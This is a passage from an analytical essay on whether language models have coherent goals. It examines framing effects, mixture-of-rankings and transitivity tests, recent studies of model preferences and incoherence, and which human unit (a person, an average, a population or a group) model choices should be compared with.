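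At a temperature close to 0, the noisy chooser's 14 and 6 become 20 and 0 for every persona, and an undecided model looks like ten firm reversers. The researcher therefore has to use a temperature at which answers can vary, and preferably more than one. Even then, the variation between runs is only an upper limit on indecision, because a short persona prompt fits many different people. One check is to give the same persona several life stories. If some stories produce nearly 20 sure answers out of 20 and others nearly none, much of the apparent indecision in the original 14 out of 20 was disagreement among the people who fit the prompt.

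The results also depend on which personas the researcher chose. Ten extreme characters will differ more from one another than ten ordinary ones. If seven of ten randomly chosen personas reverse as expected, the share in the population they were drawn from could be between about 35 and 93 percent, and more runs with the same ten personas will not narrow that range. Lin warns that standard corrections for clustered answers are unreliable when there are few clusters, and recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity checks instead.

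### Both wordings in one conversation

The crossed design uses fresh runs, so it never records two answers from the same simulated respondent. Pairing a gain answer with a loss answer from another run adds no information, because the two are independent once the prompt is fixed. Many silicon samples have the same limitation. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that most earlier studies sent each question as a separate query, which in effect randomly combined answers from simulated people with the same description.

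The alternative is to ask about both wordings in one conversation, with half the conversations in each order, and count the four possible pairs of answers. The researcher then compares these counts with the counts expected if the two answers were unrelated. Suppose the model takes the sure option 70 percent of the time under gain wording and 50 percent under loss wording when each is used in a separate conversation. If the answers were unrelated, the model would take the sure option both times in 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent, of the combined conversations.

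| Pair of answers | Unrelated answers | Fixed types | Undecided, but often repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure both times | 35% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Reverses as expected | 35% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Reverses the other way | 15% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Gambles both times | 15% | 30% | 27.5% |

In the second column, half the simulated respondents always take the sure option, 30 percent always gamble, and 20 percent follow the wording. They take the sure option both times 15 points more often than the product predicts. In a mixture whose types answer each question independently and keep the same weights under both wordings, this excess has an exact meaning:

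share sure both times − product of separate shares = covariance, across types, of p(sure | gain, type) and p(sure | loss, type)

A positive excess therefore suggests that the types who are more cautious under one wording are also more cautious under the other. An excess of zero suggests that the types have no lasting differences, or that their caution under one wording is unrelated to their caution under the other.

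But the last column comes from a single undecided chooser, with no types. Half the time it repeats its first answer, and otherwise it chooses afresh. Its pairs of answers look much like those of the fixed types, so dependence between the two answers may come either from a respondent that stays the same throughout the conversation or from a tendency to stay consistent with the first answer.

Question order helps separate these explanations. Fixed types give the same percentages whether a wording comes first or second, so the gap among second answers is still 20 points. The chooser that repeats itself takes the sure option in 60 percent of second answers under either wording, so its second-answer gap is zero. The Princeton students' gap also disappeared on their second answers. Because they had received the wordings in random order, this suggested a wish for consistency. A model's second-answer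 gap would also shrink if the first wording affected which type of respondent it simulates and that type then persisted. Fixing the persona in the prompt makes this less likely but does not exclude it.

Earlier answers can make a model's simulated participants diverge. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, simulating 30 participants in each condition. For two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, they compared ratings given in separate prompts with ratings given while the participant's earlier ones were in view. The participants diverged when earlier ratings were in view. Some rated feelings almost in proportion to the money, while others gave nearly the same strong rating to any gain. The experiment does not show whether an early rating fixed the type of respondent being simulated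 or the model simply kept later ratings in line with it.

Psychologists usually put distractor items between related questions so that people forget their first answer. A model still has that answer in its context, so a long gap may do little. It is probably more useful to disguise the second problem by changing its topic, numbers and option labels, then check whether the second answer still depends on the first. If it does, a fixed type is more plausible; otherwise the model was probably repeating an answer to a question it recognised.

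If the second problem tests a different bias, the model cannot copy its earlier answer. No answer to a sunk-cost problem obviously matches a choice about a disease, so a link between the two would suggest that one respondent persists through the conversation. To find out whether that respondent is prone to bias or merely cautious, the researcher needs both versions of both problems. She can then compare the share of conversations that show both biases with the product of the separate shares, which is the share expected if the biases were unrelated. The earlier check on the Princeton students' two problems used this kind of comparison and found no link.

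Even this may not fully separate the explanations. In the mixture account, earlier answers help determine the type, so keeping to a type and staying consistent with earlier answers may be the same process.

Ordinary error needs to be measured separately. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, recommends asking each question twice in the same words. If a person answers wrongly with probability e each time, her two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement in 18 percent of repeats would imply an error rate of 10 percent. Someone with that error rate and a firm preference would also appear to change preference between wordings 18 percent of the time, so only a higher rate is evidence that the wording mattered. In a conversation, though, a model may copy its first answer when the question is repeated, which would make the error rate look too low.

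### Majorities that go round in a circle

Another approach relies on *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and uses only one wording of each question. Suppose Ann ranks three options A-B-C, Ben ranks them B-C-A and Cara ranks them C-A-B. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle even though each person is consistent.

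Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that one person can produce the same figures. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, and she always picks the nearer one. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her ranking by distance changes with the day. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her ranking is consistent on every occasion, although the student suspects that she is irrational.

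A mixture of consistent rankings must still satisfy what Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality:

0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For a single ranking, each statement counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the score is the sum of the first two values minus the third. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the first two statements is true, the score is 1 or 0, depending on the third. If both are false, C is above B and B is above A, so the score is 0. Every consistent ranking therefore scores 0 or 1, so an average over rankings must lie between 0 and 1.

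The two-thirds cycle gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit, so it passes. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.5, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them. The excess over 1 sets a minimum share of choices that must come from a cyclical state, in which the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That state scores 2 and a consistent ranking scores at most 1, so a total of 1.5 requires at least half the choices to come from the cyclical state.

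Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. His majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1 for a mixture of rankings. Any mixture with the first two percentages would put A above C at least 80 percent of the time.

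The table compares the triangle condition with two other standards. The first requires only that the majority choices form a ranking. The second describes a chooser with one ranking and independent random noise. Such a chooser must pick A over C at least as often as it picks either A over B or B over C.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Majorities form a ranking | One ranking plus noise | Mixture of rankings |
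|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.99 | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | No | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Yes | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | No | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | All tied | Possible | Possible |

The second row is the useful one because it is evidence against a single noisy ranking and for a mixture. However, the adviser's example shows that the mixture could describe one person over time as easily as it could describe a population.

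Cycles across a model's separate runs are therefore weak evidence of incoherence. If each run picks one of Ann's, Ben's and Cara's rankings at random, a third of all sets of three answers will form a cycle (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), even though every answer came from a consistent ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that cycles become rarer as models grow more capable, but these tests rely on variation between answers, so they can't be used on a model that always gives the same answer.

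With 30 choices per pair, as in the first adviser's story, the total in the triangle condition has a standard error of about 0.15, so a mixture whose true total is exactly 1 would often have a measured total above 1 by chance. With six or more options, the percentages can also satisfy the condition for every three options even when no mixture could produce them. The researcher then has to search directly for weights on the possible rankings that reproduce all the percentages.

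Passing does not prove that there is a mixture, either. A chooser who tosses a coin for every answer gets 0.5 and passes. Birnbaum gives a more troubling example of a person who passes despite being inconsistent in every round. She answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the opposite cycle. Overall, she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%, which gives 0.98.

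His remedy is to analyse all the answers in each round together, which is the joint-answer test again. For a model, a round would have to be a single conversation, since answers from separate runs don't show which preferences occur together. That raises the same doubt about whether the model is keeping to a type or copying its earlier answers.

### Transitivity tests on language models

Researchers have applied several of these standards to models. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, released in 2023 and 2024. The models chose between gambles used in experiments on people, in five sets of five gambles and six formats, for 60,000 choices in total. Song and colleagues found substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings in only 10 of 300 tests, and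 against a majority ranking in one. All the failures came from instruction-tuned versions, mostly Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The base models' clean record may be weaker evidence for the mixture account than it seems, because it could reflect indifference or a habit of choosing by position. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would score 50 percent on every pair and pass, just as the coin-tosser does. The condition is demanding in general, since only about 5 percent of all possible sets of percentages for five options fit a mixture, but a model with no preferences falls within that 5 percent.

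Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the two orders apart and got a very different result. They showed five models pairs of short scenes, each of which violated one of seven moral principles, and asked which scene was worse. Six groups of scenes, each shown in two orders, gave 12 sets of choices per model. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first token rather than counting runs. To test for a mixture, they searched over all 5,040 rankings of the seven principles.

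| Model | Majorities form a ranking | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash together | 17 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 had a majority ranking and 13 fitted a mixture of consistent choosers. The model followed one ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the scenes changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of the seven principles to the second least bad.

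When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a majority ranking and a mixture. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it on all 12 sets. This is possible because averaging can cancel out opposite failures. For example, percentages of 90, 90 and 30 fail in one direction and 10, 10 and 70 fail in the other, but their average is 50, 50 and 50. Averaging never turns passes into a fail, because if two sets of percentages each come from a mixture, their average comes from the combined mixture. Averaging only over the two orders would be easier to defend, because it helps to cancel a preference for the first scene, whereas averaging over different scenes as well combines answers to different questions.

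The figure of 13 out of 60 is probably not firm. The preprint has a blank where it should state how large a numerical mismatch counts as a failure, so readers cannot tell how many of the 47 failures were tiny mismatches. The models also answered without reasoning first, and the scenes within a group differed in severity.

The higher count for majority rankings also doesn't mean that the models resembled one noisy person, because percentages of 90, 90 and 70 produce a majority ranking but fit neither a mixture nor one ranking with independent noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four subjects: which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had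 more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. This explanation failed in nearly every case, and it still failed when they kept the prompt and the order of options fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted models with up to five rankings, each with its own weight and noise, and used them to predict choices on held-out pairs. The mixtures matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings counts a ranking with little weight as less than one. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers.

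The factual questions cast doubt on reading these rankings as simulated people with different values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items. On jokes and city populations, the fitted models often used several rankings, but the extra ones improved predictions little or not at all. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons. One chooser who is unsure about Denver could misjudge every pair that includes it, and the fitted model could represent that chooser as several.

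## Which human unit a model's goals should be compared with

Even a test that could separate one wavering chooser from several consistent ones would not settle whether a model has goals, because judging its coherence also requires a human standard. An argument about double standards usually leaves that standard unstated:

1. Critics say that a model has no real goals because its choices depend on wording.
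2. People's choices depend on wording too.
3. People have goals.
4. So critics who deny that models have goals for this reason are applying a double standard.

The argument refutes the strong principle that any dependence on wording rules out goals. One person who reverses her choice in the disease problem and still has goals is a counterexample, and about a fifth of the students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study reversed in the expected direction. This removes one reason for denying that models have goals, but it gives no reason to think that they have any.

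Many critics would make the weaker claim that a model's choices depend too much on wording. Both that claim and the reply that people's choices depend on it just as much need a human figure for comparison. The third premise is about individuals, so group percentages alone cannot support the second premise.

We also have plenty of other evidence that people have goals. A woman who chooses the gamble in a hypothetical problem about 600 lives under one wording, and the safe option under the other, still catches the same train every morning, pays her rent and looks for a better job. Anyone who argues that a model has goals needs a comparable record of choices that stay the same when the wording changes.

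### How the wrong unit distorts the comparison

Suppose 60 of 100 office managers always insure their deliveries and 40 never do. Two managers picked at random disagree about 48 percent of the time, although each manager is perfectly consistent. If a model insures in 60 percent of its runs, two runs picked at random also differ about 48 percent of the time. Someone who compared those figures would be counting differences between people as one person's incoherence, and would wrongly conclude that the model is as coherent as a person when it is much less consistent than any of the managers.

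The opposite mistake is to treat differences between personas as one agent's incoherence. *Utility Engineering* had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and estimated how much each simulated politician valued a range of policies. The values of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. If a researcher pooled the answers of the simulated Sanders and Trump, any policy that one strongly supported and the other strongly opposed would come out near 50/50, and the pool would look like a single agent with no opinion on it.

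### One person, at a moment or over time

A person at one moment corresponds to one run of a model. A run with only one choice cannot show whether the model is coherent, because any single choice fits some set of preferences. The comparison is more useful for long runs, such as hours of work on a programming task. The user depends on the model pursuing the same goal throughout such a run. The model's earlier steps also remain available to it, much as a person at work remembers what they did that morning.

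However, the consistency may come only from the earlier text. As Lin points out, if a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first reply, later agreement with it is not evidence of a lasting trait. A person may also adjust her second answer to match her first, but she had preferences before the conversation and keeps them afterward.

Repeated runs of one prompt correspond more closely to a person over time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used them to study how advanced AI is likely to fail. It might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might act in ways that serve no goal at all. They gave models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the error into two parts:

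error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of answers around their average. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes come entirely from variance.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models did not reliably have lower error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably not look like the pursuit of a stable goal.

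This treats scatter between runs as the incoherence of one agent. But the incoherence score would also be high if thirty runs each followed a sensible plan from beginning to end and went wrong in thirty different ways. Replying to a critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, someone who appears to be one of the researchers accepts much of this point. They suggest calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency" and say that the study did not measure whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure simply "incoherence".

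The post also objects that a model with a tiny bias and a slightly less tiny variance would count as extremely incoherent, although it almost never goes wrong. The programming tasks make this easy to see. Each attempt counts as 1 if the program passes a given test and 0 if it fails. If a model passes with probability p, then:

error = 1 − p

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

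On a single test, a model that passes in 60 percent of runs scores 0.60, and a better model that passes in 95 percent scores 0.95. The measure is more informative over many tests because it distinguishes a model that always fails the same few tests from one that fails different tests each time. A high score still does not mean the model often fails.

Anthropic's summary of the research suggests that AI might fail as people often do, "by being a hot mess". To test that comparison, researchers would need to ask one person the same question on many occasions. Asking thirty people once each would not be enough, because all the variation in their answers could come from differences between people.

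Even the right human data would not make the comparison exact. Over a year, a buyer remembers her earlier choices, can resolve to stick to them, and learns which suppliers are unreliable. A model run has no access to earlier runs unless somebody saves notes from them, so repeated runs are more like the same person living the same morning again and again. The lack of memory could make a model less consistent than a person, but the unchanging circumstances could make it more consistent, so no simple correction would account for both.

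A company that uses the same prompt for thousands of customers is running the model repeatedly. If the company wants to know whether the model can do the job of one employee, it needs to compare those runs with one employee's decisions over time.

### The average person

The model quantity that matches an average person is a single set of preferences fitted to many pooled answers. *Utility Engineering* used this approach with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. Models repeatedly chose which of two outcomes they preferred, usually in ten runs per prompt at a temperature of 1, with the options shown in both orders. The analysis then gave each outcome a value that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

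P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x's mean value is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

This fit became more accurate as models grew, which *Utility Engineering* takes as a sign that value systems are emerging in them. But the formula is the same whether the variance comes from one chooser whose valuations change from run to run or from a population whose members value things differently. Each draw of values also puts all the outcomes in a consistent order, so the fitted model is a mixture of rankings. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the answers came from one agent.

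The ambiguity matters less for the largest models, because their choices were more decisive. If nearly every run picks the same outcome, the results fit both one person with firm preferences and a population that almost entirely agrees. But the accuracy measure depends only on which outcome is chosen more often, so a 55/45 split can count as a success just as a unanimous choice can.

*Utility Engineering* also makes an assumption about the chooser when it handles option order. Some models always answered "A" on certain pairs, whichever outcome had that label. The paper averages the two orders to get 50/50 and interprets the result as indifference. In support, it reports that averaging made the fitted values much better at predicting choices not used in the fit. The interpretation is plausible, but adding a small bonus, such as ten dollars, to one outcome would test it better. An indifferent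 chooser should then take that outcome in either order, while one that merely favors the first position might keep answering "A".

Economists have long debated whether one imaginary person can represent a group. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, objected that a group need not behave like a single person with consistent goals, even if each member pursues their own goals consistently. For example, suppose half of a village wants a new road to pass to the north and half wants it to the south. The average of their preferred routes runs through the village square, which nobody wants. Preferences fitted to pooled personas could similarly fail to represent any of them.

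An average can still be useful. An insurer that wants to know how many policies it will sell needs only the total. Some evidence also suggests that the fitted values apply to single answers. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, by naming the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 percent of the time. That is a substantial link, but the fitted values leave many answers unexplained.

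### A population

A model's counterpart to a human population is the set of answers it gives as many different personas, including their disagreements. This comparison suits a model because it learned from text by people who disagree, and it is the right one for silicon samples. But disagreement within a population does not mean that the population itself has confused goals, just as a town does not have a confused desire for both lower taxes and better schools when half its voters want one and half want the other.

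A model may also resemble one member of a population without resembling the population. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, compared ChatGPT's choices in economic games with those of tens of thousands of people. Where the chatbot differed from the typical person, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. This kind of comparison shows where a chatbot falls among people. A chatbot that made the same generous offer every time could pass for a generous person, but a thousand of its runs would not reproduce the variation among people.

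*Utility Engineering* also shows how a population's disagreement can become one model's uncertainty. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the public. For each question, six simulated citizens with profiles drawn from US census data voted between two outcomes. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares. If four of the six preferred one outcome, the model learned to choose it 67 percent of the time. After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of test questions, up from 73.2 percent.

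Each citizen in this example may have had a firm preference, even though the trained model's choices vary. The votes also may not form a consistent set of goals, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every voter is consistent. Training on such votes could therefore make a model represent the public better but make its goals less coherent. In the experiment, the share of open answers that named the model's highest-valued option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent after training, though this small drop could have other causes.

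Simulated people also share the same *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses for every answer, so their errors tend to be correlated. If 100 people's guesses have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about 7. Using models from several companies may not help much, since *Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more similar values, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that they also make more similar errors. Real people also share some mistakes, but they did not all learn from one training run.

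### An organised group

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if its organisation keeps its judgements consistent enough to act on. Majority voting does not guarantee this consistency. Suppose three managers must decide whether to accept a supplier, and company policy is to accept only suppliers that are both reliable and affordable.

| Manager | Reliable? | Affordable? | Accept? |
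|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but one majority judges the supplier reliable, another judges it affordable, and a third rejects it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The company can avoid it by voting only on reliability and affordability and applying its policy to the results. It would then accept the supplier even though two of its three managers would reject it, so the decision belongs to the group in a way that the result of a poll of the managers would not.

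A model's counterpart to a human group is a set of runs with a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote or a supervising model that makes the final decision. Hägele and colleagues tested a simple rule, averaging. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance were equal in a single run, error-incoherence would be 0.50 for that run but only about 0.03 for an average of 32. Whether a model counts as coherent could therefore depend on whether single runs or the group's combined answers are measured.

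Combining answers in this way works well for exam questions but often not for actions. A company cannot place an order 32 times and keep the average, and it may not be able to undo a wrong order. An organisation can also draw on members who know different things, whereas 32 runs of one model mostly repeat what that model knows.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked researchers he knew, mostly in neuroscience and machine learning, to rank 60 people, organisations, animals and AI models. Five researchers ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence, which he described partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function". Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He suggests that organisations may nevertheless be more coherent than individuals, because their internal rules direct many people's work towards one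 goal.

As Sohl-Dickstein says, this was a pilot study that measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may have had different units in mind. "Well-known human" suggests one person's conduct over a lifetime, while for AI models, raters were told to consider behaviour on the tasks people use them for. A rater could take that to mean one conversation or everything a model does for millions of users. The raters ranked models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but part of that difference could come from comparing one animal with a very large number of separate runs.

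### Who or what could have the goals

The choice of unit also depends on what is supposed to have the goals. If the whole model has them, every persona counts, and the low correlation between the simulated Sanders and Trump is evidence against a single set of values. A defender of the single-set view could reply that the model has a deeper goal that all its personas serve, as in the persona-switching mechanism that Marks and colleagues describe. But then one persona's policy choices would reveal little about that goal.

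*Utility Engineering* found some internal evidence of values. A simple statistical method could predict an outcome's fitted value from the model's internal state while it read about that outcome, and it predicted better for larger models. This information isn't necessarily a goal of the model's own, because a model has to represent that people would think an asteroid impact terrible in order to write convincingly about one. Repeating the test while the model answered as different politicians would help show whose values these are. If the predicted values changed with the politician, they would seem to belong to the character rather than the model.

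The goals may instead belong to the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues describe as the character that training selects. If so, answers the model gives while playing Trump do not count against the Assistant's coherence, just as a villain's lines do not count against the actor's honesty. It would then be natural to compare the Assistant with one person over time, using only runs in which the Assistant is speaking. Those runs have to be identified without looking at whether the choices agree, which is difficult. Otherwise, a defender could blame every inconsistent answer on some other character, and no evidence could show that the Assistant was incoherent.

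The goals might instead belong to a single conversation. Two runs that choose different suppliers would then be two agents who disagree, so there would be no frame reversal. This view fits the lack of memory between runs. But it makes variation between runs irrelevant to coherence, so a model that gave random answers in every new conversation would have no inconsistent agents. It also makes long-term goals hard to attribute, since an agent that exists for one question can hardly plan for next year.

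Someone who thinks the model only plays roles, as Shanahan and colleagues do, could deny that any of these has goals. The double-standard argument does not answer this view, which does not rest on framing effects and would apply equally to a model whose choices never changed with wording. The argument works only against critics who would accept that a sufficiently consistent model had goals.

### A purchasing agent and an insured supplier

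Suppose a company uses a model to buy parts, and each order is worth £90,000. With an insured supplier, the company is certain to keep £60,000 of that value. With an uninsured one, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping all £90,000 and a one-third chance of keeping nothing. When the prompt describes the choice this way, in terms of what the company keeps, the model picks the insured supplier in 70 percent of runs. When the prompt describes the same outcomes as a certain loss of £30,000 with the insured supplier or a one-third chance of losing £90,000 with the uninsured one, the model picks the insured supplier in 40 percent of runs.

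| Human unit | Human data to collect | Verdict it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A person at one moment | One buyer's choices under both wordings in a single session | Whether one run keeps to a policy; the 70 and 40 percent cannot show this |
| A person over time | The same buyer's choices under each wording on many days | Whether the agent is as steady as an individual buyer |
| An average | The percentage of buyers who choose insurance under each wording | Whether the agent would insure as many orders as buyers do |
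| A population | Many buyers' answers to both wordings, with repeats | Whether personas reproduce the differences between buyers |
| An organised group | Final decisions of purchasing departments under both wordings | Whether the agent's runs and voting rule give a policy as stable as a department's |

If the agent is compared with one person over time, most of its inconsistency comes from variation between runs with the same wording. Two such runs disagree 42 percent of the time under gain wording and 48 percent under loss wording, an average of 45 percent. Two runs with different wordings disagree 54 percent of the time, only 9 points more. If experienced buyers disagreed with themselves in 10 percent of repeats, the agent would be much less coherent than a buyer, mostly because its choices vary even when the wording stays the same. If they did so in 45 percent, the agent would be as consistent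 as they are under fixed wording, and the comparison would depend on whether a change of wording affected them as much.

The averages could match perfectly and still not support any conclusion about goals. If buyers as a group also chose insurance 70 and 40 percent of the time, the company could replace them with the agent and expect to insure about as many orders. But between 30 and 60 percent of those buyers could switch from the insured supplier to the other when the wording changes to losses. The rest might all choose the same supplier under either wording, which the agent does not reliably do.

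To compare the agent with a population, the company could combine each persona prompt with each wording, as described earlier. If some personas always insured and others never did, the company could say that the agent imitates a divided profession, and it would have to judge each persona's coherence separately.

Combining runs by majority vote can make the effect of wording larger. If the company takes a majority vote of 11 runs, it chooses insurance 92 percent of the time under gain wording and 25 percent under loss wording. Its decisions become more consistent under each wording, but the framing gap more than doubles. The company could instead pool 100 votes from each wording. On average, 55 percent of the votes would favour insurance, and the insured supplier would win about 92 percent of the time, however the original offer was worded. This stable policy would belong to the company's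 procedure, since wording would still sway each run as much as before.

Without such a rule, the uninsured supplier could raise its share of the company's orders from 30 to 60 percent by getting its offers described in terms of losses instead of gains. This is true whichever human unit the company uses to judge the agent.
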